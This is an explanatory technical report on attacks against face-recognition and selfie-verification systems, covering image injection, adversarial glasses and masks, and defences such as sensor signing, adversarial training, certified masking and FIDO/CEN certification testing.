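Even on a phone with unaltered software, someone could replace a picture as it travels from the image sensor to the processor. Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, explains that this link normally has no encryption or authentication, so the processor accepts false data as coming from the camera. If an app then signs the false picture, the signature will be valid.

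Jang proposes that the sensor and processor first authenticate each other. The sensor would then encrypt each frame and attach a code that exposes any change and a number that prevents anyone from replaying an old frame. Jang presents a design and a plan for building it, but does not test it against attackers. Jang also notes that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted the signing keys from Canon and Nikon cameras, which compromised both companies' photo authentication systems.

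Apple introduced signing at the sensor on its iPhone 18 Pro models in September 2026. Apple (2026) describes a camera mode called Reference Image, in which the sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, before the operating system receives them. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the two signatures made on the phone as

σ_S = Sign_S(R ‖ h)

σ_E = Sign_E(H(σ_S) ‖ M)

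Here R is the raw picture, h is a digest of the timestamp and device records, and M is selected camera data. H condenses the first signature into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins items together. The sensor makes the first signature, and a separate security processor makes the second. Changing a pixel invalidates the first signature, and replacing that signature invalidates the second. Apple's servers check both, turn the raw data into an ordinary picture and add a final signature.

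This should stop the substitution that Jang describes, but it isn't yet a practical defence for selfie checks. It works only with the phone's main rear camera. Apple prices the cheapest model at $1,199 and makes the feature opt-in, and at launch people couldn't take such pictures in the EU or China. The timestamps alone also can't show that someone took the photo after the bank asked for it, because the earliest possible capture time comes from a token that the phone renews about every 15 minutes on average.

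As with attestation, an attacker can still point the camera at a screen. Developers raised this objection soon after the launch, and some questioned whether identity verification was the right use for the feature, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* reports that some Sony cameras record depth information to show that a photo depicts a three-dimensional scene. This should expose a flat screen, but a mask might pass because it also has depth. There are no published error rates for face checks with either approach.

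Another method works with ordinary cameras. Small differences between the pixels of a sensor leave a faint noise pattern in its pictures that can identify the camera. *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) reports that deepfakes made from several cameras' photos passed a liveness check but failed a test of this pattern. The researchers wrote the liveness check themselves, and it was easy to pass because it looked only for blinking and eye movements. A bank would also need earlier pictures from the customer's camera for comparison, so it couldn't use the test on new customers, and existing customers would have to register again after changing phones.

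Apple's version of signing also poses a privacy risk, because its servers must decrypt the raw photo to process it. Apple says that nobody, including Apple, can see the image. Husain and Nguyen argue that the public safeguards prove which program handled the photo but not what the program did with it. To demonstrate this, they built two small servers that passed the same checks and returned identical pictures for all 27 test photos, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data from a machine-learning calculation on each photo. Dividing one set of the stored numbers by another recovered a 64-by-64-pixel copy of the photo almost exactly. The experiment didn't involve Apple's servers and isn't evidence that Apple keeps anything. But a bank that required such photos would be asking its customers to trust both Apple and the bank with an authenticated picture of their face.

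## Experiments on resisting printed and worn patterns

Checks on the camera and the phone can't stop an attack with printed glasses, because the camera is genuine and its picture shows what was in front of it. Researchers have tried four other approaches. They train the recogniser on faces that already carry patterns, find the pattern and cover it before recognition, design the system so that no pattern below a certain size can change its result, or add a sensor that a print can't easily control. Most of the experiments below put patterns on digital or simulated faces. Printing and photographing a pattern weaken it, so a defence that works in these experiments should also work against the same pattern on paper.

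### Training on faces that carry patterns

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model and corrects it. The aim is to find the model settings θ that solve

min_θ E [ max_δ L(f(x + M · δ; θ), y) ]

where x is a photograph, y is the right identity, M marks the region the attacker may change, δ is the change and L measures the model's error. The inner part looks for the most damaging pattern, and the outer part adjusts the model to get the answer right anyway.

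Adversarial training usually prepares a model for faint changes to every pixel. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested this method against the 2016 eyeglass frames, using models trained to recognize ten people. The most resistant model identified fewer than 40% of photos correctly under a strong attack, and fewer than 70% with no attack. The training was poorly suited to the glasses, which change a small area a lot.

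The team then trained the model on photos with patterned rectangles. For each photo, the computer slid a grey rectangle covering about 10% of the image over the face to find where it most disrupted recognition, then computed a pattern to fill it. The table gives accuracy on test photos with square patches of various sizes.

| Share of image under the patch | Ordinary model | Model trained on rectangles |
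|---|---|---|
| None | 99.30% | 99.30% |
| 5% | 80.69% | 98.72% |
| 10% | 41.21% | 97.83% |
| 15% | 19.41% | 97.18% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 81.24% |
| 25% | 5.75% | 24.19% |

The defense protected the model without reducing its ordinary accuracy, which looks almost too good, and the test was fairly easy. The attack had to use the same patch on everyone, at a random position. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) also points out that the model had only ten people to tell apart, all of whom were in its training data. A bank's system has to compare people who were not in its training data.

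Two of the three researchers later helped to build *FACESEC*, which put the method through a harder test. The team retrained five models, each of which recognised 100 people, on rectangles and attacked them with eyeglass frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and face masks with a coarse grid of colours. The masks still produced dodging in more than 70% of attempts on four of the five models. One of the four, VGGFace, had accuracy above 70% against the frames and stickers. On the fifth model, FaceNet, retraining cut the masks' success from 100% to 24% but helped much less against frames and stickers.

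A mask covers far more of the face than the training rectangle, which might explain the four failures but can't explain FaceNet's result. A developer apparently has to test each model against each kind of object. Kilany and Mahfouz similarly say that adversarial training in general protects against particular attacks, leaves models open to others, and takes longer than normal training.

Later tests also found that the rectangle method reduced accuracy on faces without an attack. In *RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a model that could recognise 100 people was 80.1% accurate with the method, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary model. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same loss when comparing pairs of faces, from 88.9% to 79.6%. Both groups were promoting a rival defence and had little reason to tune this one carefully, but bad tuning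 alone can't easily explain a loss of about nine points in two separate tests.

*FACESEC* also measured how much an operator gains by keeping the model secret. Against models that chose from a fixed list of people and had no special training, eyeglass frames succeeded at dodging in 98% to 100% of attempts when the attacker knew everything about the model, and in 3% to 23% when the attacker knew nothing about it. Most of the benefit came from hiding the network's design. Stickers defeated FaceNet 92% of the time when the attacker knew only the design, and 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training data. Secrecy helped much less with the two tested systems that compare embeddings, as most current products do. Frames computed without inside knowledge succeeded 54% of the time against FaceNet and 79% against VGGFace.

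### Finding the pattern and covering it

A computed pattern usually doesn't look like skin, so software can try to find it and blank it out. The recogniser then uses the rest of the face.

Liu and colleagues trained a network to mark which pixels belong to a pattern. Its training examples had irregular, cloud-like shapes covering 2% to 30% of the image, so that it wouldn't detect only rectangles. They also trained the recogniser on faces with similar shapes cut out of them. The table shows accuracy against dodging.

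| Defence | No pattern | Glasses | Sticker | Respirator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Training on rectangles | 80.1% | 3.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% |
| Finding and covering | 94.0% | 91.4% | 92.6% | 87.5% |

The finder was so accurate that giving the recogniser the pattern's exact location would have raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points for any of the three objects. Training the recogniser on incomplete faces made a large difference. With the same finder but an ordinary recogniser, accuracy with glasses was only 63.8%. That training also explains why the defended system did better than the undefended one on faces with no pattern. The test was easier for the defence than real life would be, because the attack could change each pixel by at most 30% of the full range, and ink on a pair of frames has no such limit.

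The team also tried the finder, without retraining it, on five models that compare embeddings, with the threshold set to allow one false match in 1,000. A small model did worst with the mask, accepting 98.2% of genuine pairs with no pattern but only 66.3% when one of the pictures had a patterned mask. A transformer accepted 99.7% with no pattern and 95.6% with the mask. The transformer was also more resistant without the finder. With only JPEG compression as a defence, it accepted 91% of pairs with patterned glasses, against 8.4% for the small model. This fits the face-paint trial, in which all three transformers stayed above 90% with no special defence.

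Other designs repair the image. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) describes DIFFender, which repeatedly adds noise to the image and uses an image-generating model to remove it. Regions that come out differently each time are probably part of a pattern, and the model paints over them. On a standard set of faces, accuracy was 100% without an attack and 81.1% and 60.7% under two attacks. Repair is riskier on a face than on a road sign because the model has to guess what a covered eye looks like, so the repainted eye can't help identify the person.

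A system can also reject the picture. Xie, Luo and Lu (2023), in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*, cut the image into pieces and treat the whole picture as an attack if any piece looks like one. Wu and colleagues consider detection weaker than a correct answer, because the operator still has to decide what to do next. This matters less for a phone, which can ask for a PIN, than for a street camera, which can detect a strange pattern but still can't identify the wearer, though an officer could go and look.

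The finder is a neural network, so an attacker who has a copy can compute a pattern that fools both it and the recogniser. The makers of the 2018 eyeglass frames had already done this to a detector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their finder is vulnerable when used alone, and add a second step. This step divides the image into 64 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and blanks a whole square if the finder marks more than 14 of its 196 pixels. The attacker then has to hide nearly all of the pattern from the finder. The second step also covers more of the face, which reduces accuracy somewhat against attackers who know nothing about the defence. With glasses, accuracy falls from 91.4% to 84.7%.

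### A guarantee for small patches

Certified methods work without trying to detect the pattern. The best known, PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), masks one part of the image after another and compares the recogniser's predictions. If one of the masks is certain to cover the whole pattern, at least one prediction is unaffected by it.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, give the exact condition for that. Along one side of the image, take a mask of width M whose left edge is at x, and a patch of width 2r centred at C. The mask covers the whole patch if and only if

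x + r ≤ C ≤ x + M − r

The same must hold from top to bottom. To leave no gaps, neighbouring masks can be at most M − 2r apart.

Suppose an aligned face is 112 pixels wide and the operator wants protection against any square patch up to 16 pixels wide, about 2% of the image. With masks 32 pixels wide, the starting positions can be 32 − 16 = 16 pixels apart. Masks starting at 0, 16, 32, 48, 64 and 80 cover the full width of the image, and using the same six positions vertically gives 36 masks. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one mask covers it completely. For example, a patch running horizontally from pixel 37 to pixel 53 fits within the masks that run from 32 to 64.

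That still leaves the problem of telling which of the 36 answers to believe. PatchCleanser uses a second round, which *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) sets out step by step:

1. Apply each mask alone. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn.
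3. If one of these minority answers never changes, return it. If they all change, return the majority answer.

The guarantee holds for a clean image x with the right answer y when

f(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ) = y for every pair of masks i ≤ j

where ⊙ means applying a mask. With 36 masks, this takes 666 checks, counting each mask on its own.

The procedure works because one of the masks, *k*, hides the patch. With *k* applied, the attacked and clean pictures are identical, so the answer is y. If all the answers agree, they must all be y. If a wrong answer is in the minority, adding *k* changes it to y, so the procedure rejects it. If the wrong answer has the majority, *k* is in the minority, and its answer stays y whatever other mask is added, so the procedure accepts it. This reasoning holds whatever the patch looks like, so knowing the procedure doesn't help the attacker.

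Agreement on a live picture shows only that the system would give the same answer with the patch hidden, and that answer could still be wrong. A tester can run the 666 checks only on clean pictures of known people. Certified accuracy is the share of these test pictures that pass, so an operator has to assume that pictures of future visitors will resemble them.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser sorted a standard collection of general photographs into 1,000 categories with 83.9% accuracy, and had 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. Lyu and colleagues improved certified accuracy by up to 13.4% with only one round of masking, because they arranged the masks so that several hide each possible patch. They tested objects and scenes, with patches covering up to 3% of the image.

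### Why faces are harder to certify

A classifier can still tell a dog from a cat when most of the photograph is hidden, because the legs, the tail and the lawn can each help identify it. Losing part of the image matters more in face recognition, because an aligned face fills the picture and the system has to tell it apart from thousands of others with the same layout. The information that identifies a face is also concentrated around the eyes, where people wear glasses.

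The 2016 frames covered only 6.5% of the image, but a rectangle around them has to span both eyes. In the 112-pixel example, a rectangle of 90 by 30 pixels covers more than a fifth of the image, and the mask has to be larger than the rectangle. Certification also tests masks in pairs, so one could hide the eyes while the other hides the mouth, leaving only the nose and part of the cheeks for identifying the person.

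When Liu and colleagues ran PatchCleanser on faces, accuracy was 92.7% with no pattern and 63.2% with a sticker, but only 5.2% with glasses and 0.4% with a respirator mask. The objects were presumably larger than the patch that PatchCleanser's masks were meant to hide, so these results don't refute its guarantee. They do show that a guarantee for small patches is little evidence of protection against the objects that people actually wear.

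*PatchDEMUX* (2025) defines coverage relative to a chosen set of patch positions, so an operator could protect only the places where glasses sit, though an attacker could then switch to a hat. The traffic-sign study trains its model on masked images, which should help more pictures pass the checks without weakening the guarantee. This training could also help with faces, given how much cut-out shapes helped Liu and colleagues' recogniser.

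Verification also allows a simpler rule than PatchCleanser's. The system could accept someone only if the similarity score stays above the threshold μ under every single mask:

min_i s(x ⊙ mᵢ, e) > μ

where e is the enrolled embedding. An impersonator's patch disappears under at least one mask, and if the impersonator's own face would fail under that mask, the system rejects them. One round is enough. The cost falls on genuine users, who have to pass 36 times, including with their eyes covered. A watchlist would need the reverse rule, with an alert if any masked version matches, and that gives every innocent passer-by 36 chances to set one off.

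The proof assumes that the patch changes only the pixels it covers. A pattern that misleads the earlier alignment step could shift or rotate the whole crop, and the proof would no longer apply. In their 2024 survey of physical attacks, Wang and colleagues note that researchers have rarely applied certified methods to face recognition.

### Attackers who know the defence

In a 2025 study, Yang and colleagues attacked several defences twice, first with a pattern computed to fool only the recogniser and then with patterns computed to defeat the defence as well. They used simulated heads reconstructed from photographs, and patterns that covered 8% of the image. The first pattern was designed to work from different angles.

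The team's own defence moves the camera after the first picture. A trained controller chooses how to rotate the view, and the recogniser combines each new view with the earlier ones. The defence builds on *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), which chose each move for its immediate benefit instead of planning several ahead. The table compares it with training on rectangles and with two methods that find and remove patterns, Segment and Complete and PatchZero. The columns marked "informed" show results for the most successful attack that took the defence into account.

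| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Impersonation | Impersonation, informed | Dodging | Dodging, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 89.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Training on rectangles | 79.6% | 89.9% | 96.6% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Segment and Complete | 80.6% | 22.1% | 51.7% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| PatchZero | 85.9% | 27.3% | 99.0% | 20.4% | 98.0% |
| Moving camera | 89.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 13.5% | 14.4% |

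PatchZero appears to be a decent defence against attackers who don't know about it, but it gives almost no protection against those who do. Tests with uninformed attackers are therefore a badly misleading guide to choosing a patch finder.

The moving camera resisted the attacks without losing accuracy on ordinary faces. But the study used only about 100 pairs of people per attack, so the true rate behind a measured impersonation rate of 7.4% could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. The defense's designers also chose the informed attacks, and outsiders often find stronger ones. Among the methods discussed here, only the certified ones rule out stronger attacks, and only for patches of the assumed size.

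To succeed, the system had to choose informative views and combine them well, not just collect more of them. When the camera moved at random, impersonation fell to between 4% and 8% for three kinds of pattern, but the pattern designed for different angles still succeeded 77% of the time. A fixed street camera can't choose its views, though an app that asks someone to turn their head could come close.

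### Depth and infrared

A depth sensor is good at detecting a flat photograph but less good at detecting printed glasses, because the person wearing them has a real head. Its main benefit is that the recogniser can compare the shape of the face, which ink doesn't change, as well as its colours. Wei and colleagues report that flat accessories are easier for anti-spoofing checks to detect and less effective on commercial systems. Attackers can partly overcome these limits with printed masks that have their own relief, such as AT3D.

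A defence that uses depth has to measure it, because software that estimates depth from an ordinary picture can be misled by patterns in that picture. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (2026) shows that coloured patches on face images also produce large errors in estimated depth maps. A sensor that measures distance with its own light shouldn't have the same errors.

Infrared alone isn't enough, since the near-infrared glasses described earlier defeated it. Adding a colour camera should help, because one printed pattern would then have to work in both kinds of light. A filter that blocks infrared stops attacks that shine invisible light into the lens. Wang and colleagues say that many cameras now have this filter, but an infrared camera can't use one.

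These arguments rest mostly on how the sensors work. The face experiments described above used ordinary images, so they don't show how much accuracy a depth or infrared sensor would add against a worn pattern.

### What an operator can do without a new model

The simplest defence is to ask people to take off their glasses, hat or mask. It works against patterns nobody has invented yet and requires no knowledge of the recogniser. An app can do the same if it reliably detects glasses and stops until the user removes them. This defence doesn't work for a camera that watches a crowd, and it is less practical against face paint, which takes longer to remove than a hat.

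Requiring a match in several frames helps against patterns that work only occasionally. Two of the impersonations in the 2016 study matched in about one picture in six. If a door required seven matches in ten frames, and the frames were independent, such a pattern would succeed about once in 3,700 attempts. Real frames resemble each other, so it would succeed more often than that. The rule would not stop the two pairs of glasses in that study that matched every time. In a watchlist system, it would help the wearer, who could go unnoticed by spoiling four frames out of ten. Such a system should instead look for a good match anywhere in the recording.

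Setting the threshold involves the same conflict, since a stricter one makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. A bank can reasonably raise the threshold and let the occasional rejected customer try again, but a police force worried about disguises would have to lower it. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 cut missed passes from 10.7% to 6.2% but multiplied false alerts by seven.

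Covering part of the face makes it harder to choose a threshold. The small model that accepted only 66.3% of genuine pairs with a mask rejected the rest because they scored below a threshold chosen for uncovered faces. Lowering the threshold would accept more genuine pairs, but also more strangers. Where staff are available, the operator could use two thresholds, say 0.40 and 0.60, and ask for another picture without the glasses when a score falls between them.

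## Standards, certification and government tests

A bank choosing a face check can't easily repeat the experiments described so far, so it may ask the supplier for a certificate from an independent laboratory. The laboratory attacks a particular configuration of the product according to a written plan and counts how often the product accepts an attack or rejects a genuine user. A pass means the product stayed within the certification scheme's limits against those attacks.

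### Photographs, screens and masks

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing PAD. It defines how laboratories should count and report attacks, and certification schemes add their own pass marks. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that wants to reduce the use of passwords, has one such scheme. Its rulebook, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), sorts attack objects by how hard they are to make.

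| Level | Effort | Examples for faces | Kinds the laboratory must test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day, no expertise | Printed photo; photo on a phone; cheap deepfake made from one photo and shown on a screen | 6 |
| B | Under a week, some expertise | Paper mask; video of the victim; cheap deepfake made from several pictures or a video | 8 |
| C | Over a week, experts | Silicone or ceramic mask; 3D-printed face; more sophisticated deepfake | None |

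The laboratory recruits 15 people and makes one object of each kind for each person, for a total of 210 objects. It presents each object to the product ten times, which makes 150 attempts per kind and 2,100 overall. A remote identity check fails if it accepts more than 10 of the 150 attempts with any one kind, or more than 84 of the 2,100 overall. For face unlocking on a device, the lower certification levels allow up to 22 of the 150.

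These limits apply to the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks that the whole system accepts as the victim. An attack that gets past the liveness check but doesn't match the victim's face doesn't count toward IAPAR, so IAPAR can be much lower than APCER for the same attacks. If the product doesn't react at all to a material, the laboratory may stop after three objects and record 0%.

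Fourteen kinds of object may also be less varied than they sound. Photos from two different models of printer count as two kinds, and so do photos on two different phones. FIDO has to approve the selection, and the laboratory must tailor four of the Level B kinds to the product's technology, which should prevent the choices that add the least variety. But the laboratory has to send the supplier its recipes and materials well in advance. A supplier could use that time to train its software on the same objects, which it couldn't do before a real attack because criminals don't give notice.

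The supplier chooses the threshold but must use the same one in the tests with attackers and those with genuine users. Otherwise, a supplier could pass the attacker tests with a strict setting and the genuine-user tests with a lenient one. The genuine users must also try the product under varying conditions, such as different lighting. This rule is sensible because low light badly affected some products in the test by Howard and colleagues.

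### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a product accepts none of the 150 attempts with one kind of object. Its true acceptance rate *p* could still be above zero. The highest rate compatible with no success in *n* independent attempts, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 150 attempts, this gives a limit of about 2%. The attempts aren't independent, though, because the laboratory presents each object ten times. If all ten presentations of an object had the same result, the test would contain only 15 separate trials, and the limit would be 18%. The correct limit is probably between these two figures.

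If none of the 2,100 attempts succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate would fall to 0.14%, so as many as 140 of every 100,000 attacks could still succeed. This limit holds only if the attempts were independent and every kind of object was equally likely to succeed.

Chance can also help a weak product pass. A product that accepted 10% of attempts with one kind of paper mask would have about one chance in nine of making no more than 10 errors in 150. The rules allow for chance in rejections of genuine users by requiring the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to be below the limit, but they make no such allowance for attacks. FIDO responds that suppliers aim for much lower error rates than the rules require because they can't risk failing.

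The rules limit a remote identity check to five tries per user. A product that accepted one kind of object in exactly 10 of 150 attempts would have a 29% chance of accepting it at least once in five independent tries. An attacker could therefore use an object that the laboratory already found to work occasionally, without having to find a new weakness in the product.

Published results are often far better than the pass mark. The Paypers' *iProov's Dynamic Liveness solution earns FIDO Certification* reports more than 10,000 tests in which the product accepted no attacks and rejected 0.14% of genuine users. That total apparently includes the genuine users, so 10,000 would be the wrong number to use in the formula above. Under FIDO's rules, the laboratory sends its report only to the supplier and FIDO. Only the supplier may share it with anyone else, so buyers see good scores more often than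 narrow passes.

### Government measurements

In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an evaluation of 82 presentation attack detection (PAD) algorithms from 45 developers. It covered only passive software that works on ordinary pictures. NIST tested the algorithms against nine types of attack, covering both impersonation and dodging. Some algorithms detected two or three types well, but none detected all nine.

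This looks hard to reconcile with certificates that report no successful attacks. Part of the explanation is that certified products can use other evidence. iProov's product, for example, shines changing colours on the face. Another part is that NIST reported on every algorithm it tested, whereas a company that fails certification needn't announce it.

The US Department of Homeland Security also began a series of remote identity tests in 2023. It tested the document check, face comparison and liveness detection separately, which makes it easier to tell which part of a system is weak. *Biometric testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow* (Burt, October 2026) reported that both agencies and European regulators were raising their requirements.

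### Testing injection attacks

The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only what an attacker shows to the sensor, so a product can hold a PAD certificate without being tested against a virtual camera. The European standards body CEN published the specification CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024 to fill this gap. It counts each combination of an injection method and a kind of false image as a different attack, so a laboratory might test the same deepfake twice, first through a virtual camera and then through an altered app.

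The specification in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* does not cover presentation attacks or attacks at later points, such as changing the similarity score. It also does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that store keys, so a pass is not evidence that a phone's attestation hardware is sound.

The planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, uses CEN's European specification as its starting document. Its first working draft, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), gives a detailed plan, but its numbers may differ from CEN's and could still change.

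| Level | Methods of injection | Kinds of false image | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None; a statement of conformity is enough | None | 2 to 3 days, or the developer's own assessment |
| Substantial | At least 2 | At least 10 | 25 days |
| High | At least 3 | At least 15 | At least 30 days |

At the two upper levels, the laboratory must include methods and images that the product's security documents don't list, so the supplier has less opportunity to prepare than it does with FIDO's advance recipes. The laboratory also runs at least 300 genuine transactions, and the draft recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them. That limit is generous for a bank, since a product at the limit would lose or annoy about one honest customer in seven.

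The pass rule is quite different from FIDO's. If an attack gets through once, the laboratory tries to reproduce it. If it succeeds again, the laboratory scores its difficulty, and the product fails if the score falls within the level sought for the product. This strictness makes sense because an attacker can automate an injection method once it works.

The score adds points for the time, expertise, inside information and equipment that the attack requires, the difficulty of getting hold of the product and the victim's likeness, and the presence of anyone watching. The laboratory scores the discovery of the attack and its repetition separately. Suppose that an expert takes three working weeks to find an attack, using public information, ordinary equipment and easily found photos. A less expert person can then repeat it in a day with nobody watching. The score would be

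(6 + 5) + (3 + 2) = 16

where each bracket adds the points for time and expertise. Scores from 10 to 19 are "basic", those from 30 to 39 are "substantial", and anything from 40 up is "high". A product seeking the Substantial level would fail because of this attack. Even if several kinds of expert needed more than 25 days to find an attack and as long again to repeat it, the score would be only 33, and the product would still fail.

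But a laboratory that has 25 days for the whole evaluation, including the paperwork, is unlikely to discover an attack that takes longer than that. A patient criminal group has no such deadline. The laboratory can also miss an attack that works only occasionally. If an attack succeeds one time in 50 and the laboratory tries it ten times, there is an 82% chance that all ten tries fail, assuming they are independent.

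A product can also pass at the Substantial level even if the laboratory has defeated it with an attack rated High. The draft treats such an attack as a remaining risk, so a buyer should ask for the report as well as the certificate, though the developer can keep the report private. Carta, who edits both the European and the international document and directs a testing laboratory, acknowledges that no system is invulnerable.

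### Who offers the tests and who requires them

iBeta, an American testing laboratory, launched tests against CEN/TS 18099 in June 2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post, explains that its Level 2 (Substantial) covers virtual webcams and simulated phones. Level 3 (High) adds changes deep in a phone's operating system. iBeta counts an attack as blocked whichever part of the product stops it. This is fair to the supplier, but the result may not hold for a bank that switches that part off.

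The names of the levels can mislead buyers, because laboratories may not yet define the levels in the same way. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* describes a pass at "Level 2 (High)", but at iBeta, High is Level 3. David Yambay of iBeta also puts the upper limit of a Level 3 test at a score of 49, while the ISO draft sets no upper limit for High.

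iProov's certificate is a useful example of what buyers learn. According to iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, the product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of testing and rejected 1.3% of genuine users. If the laboratory ran only the minimum of 300 genuine transactions in the ISO draft, that would be four rejections, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.4%.

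More certificates followed in autumn 2026. In October, Burt (2026) reported that Idemia PS's injection attack detection had blocked every bypass attempt in an evaluation by BixeLab. In November, Persona (2026) announced that its Android software kit had passed at the High level. That pass is not evidence about Persona's check in a browser, where a virtual camera is usually easier to use.

FIDO's January 2025 rules for remote face checks require the supplier to describe its protections against injection in writing. The laboratory only has to confirm that the description meets the requirement, and doesn't have to attempt an injection. Yet FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification*, a page promoting the certificate, lists injection attacks among the threats tested. The rules may have changed since. In February 2026, Chris Allgrove of the laboratory Ingenium said that FIDO had added injection requirements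 to its separate certification for biometric components, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*. An older FIDO certificate isn't proof that anyone tried to inject video.

ISO/IEC 25456 was still a working draft in June 2026. iBeta expected publication in 2027, though Allgrove had said in February that a mature standard was almost two years away. *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, published by Biometric Update in July, reports discussion of a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would recognise. ISO has also approved work on a separate standard for testing deepfake detection, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*.

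Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that European providers of legally recognised electronic signatures and similar services face a deadline at the end of 2026 for testing against presentation and injection attacks. Their testing must also cover the accuracy of the face comparison.

In the United States, NIST's 2025 identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, require remote identity services to use technical controls that make it more likely that an image came from a genuine sensor. These controls can include detecting virtual cameras, simulated phones and altered phones. iProov points out that the guidelines refer to CEN/TS 18099, but that reference doesn't by itself make a certificate compulsory.

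### No test for adversarial glasses

FIDO's example objects don't include glasses, hats or clothing with an adversarial pattern. The injection draft's examples, which are replays, edited or morphed pictures, deepfakes and synthetic faces, don't include adversarial patterns either. A laboratory might be able to propose printed glasses as one of FIDO's four tailored objects, but the test concentrates on attacks that require little expertise, and computing an adversarial pattern takes considerable expertise.

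These tests cover dodging even less. FIDO quotes a definition of presentation attack that includes trying not to be recognised, but its error rate counts only attacks in which the system accepts the attacker as the victim. A mask that makes its wearer unrecognisable would therefore be a failed attack. NIST's 2023 evaluation included dodging, for example with a medical-style mask over part of the face, but it tested whether software detected the attack, not whether a watchlist system could still identify the wearer.

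The omission matters little to a bank, because its attackers have simpler methods. But these certificates are almost no help to a police force buying cameras for a watchlist. The force would need a test more like the corridor trial of the 2021 fabric mask, but with a wider range of disguises.

### Does a certificate go out of date?

The best argument for certification is that Zhang and colleagues closely studied 12 apps that nobody had tested in this way and judged all of them vulnerable to camera hijacking. A laboratory given 25 days and required to try at least two injection methods would probably have found that weakness before customers did. Carta also notes that without common rules, laboratories could invent their own test plans. A supplier could then choose the easiest one.

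The main objection to certification is that attackers can change their methods after the test, while the certificate stays the same. Allgrove accepts that a certificate provides less assurance over time and recommends repeating tests regularly, using realistic attacks instead of a checklist or document review. Allgrove's laboratory sells such tests, but the advice follows from how quickly attack tools change.

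Difficulty scores solve part of this problem, because an attack's score falls once somebody turns an expert's method into a program that takes less time and expertise to use. If the product is tested again, an attack that a laboratory excused as High one year could make it fail at the Substantial level the next. CEN's own specification has an initial life of three years, with a review after two, which is long compared with the life of a face-swapping program. A bank could reasonably write shorter intervals into its contract and require a new test whenever the supplier changes the detector or extends it to another platform.
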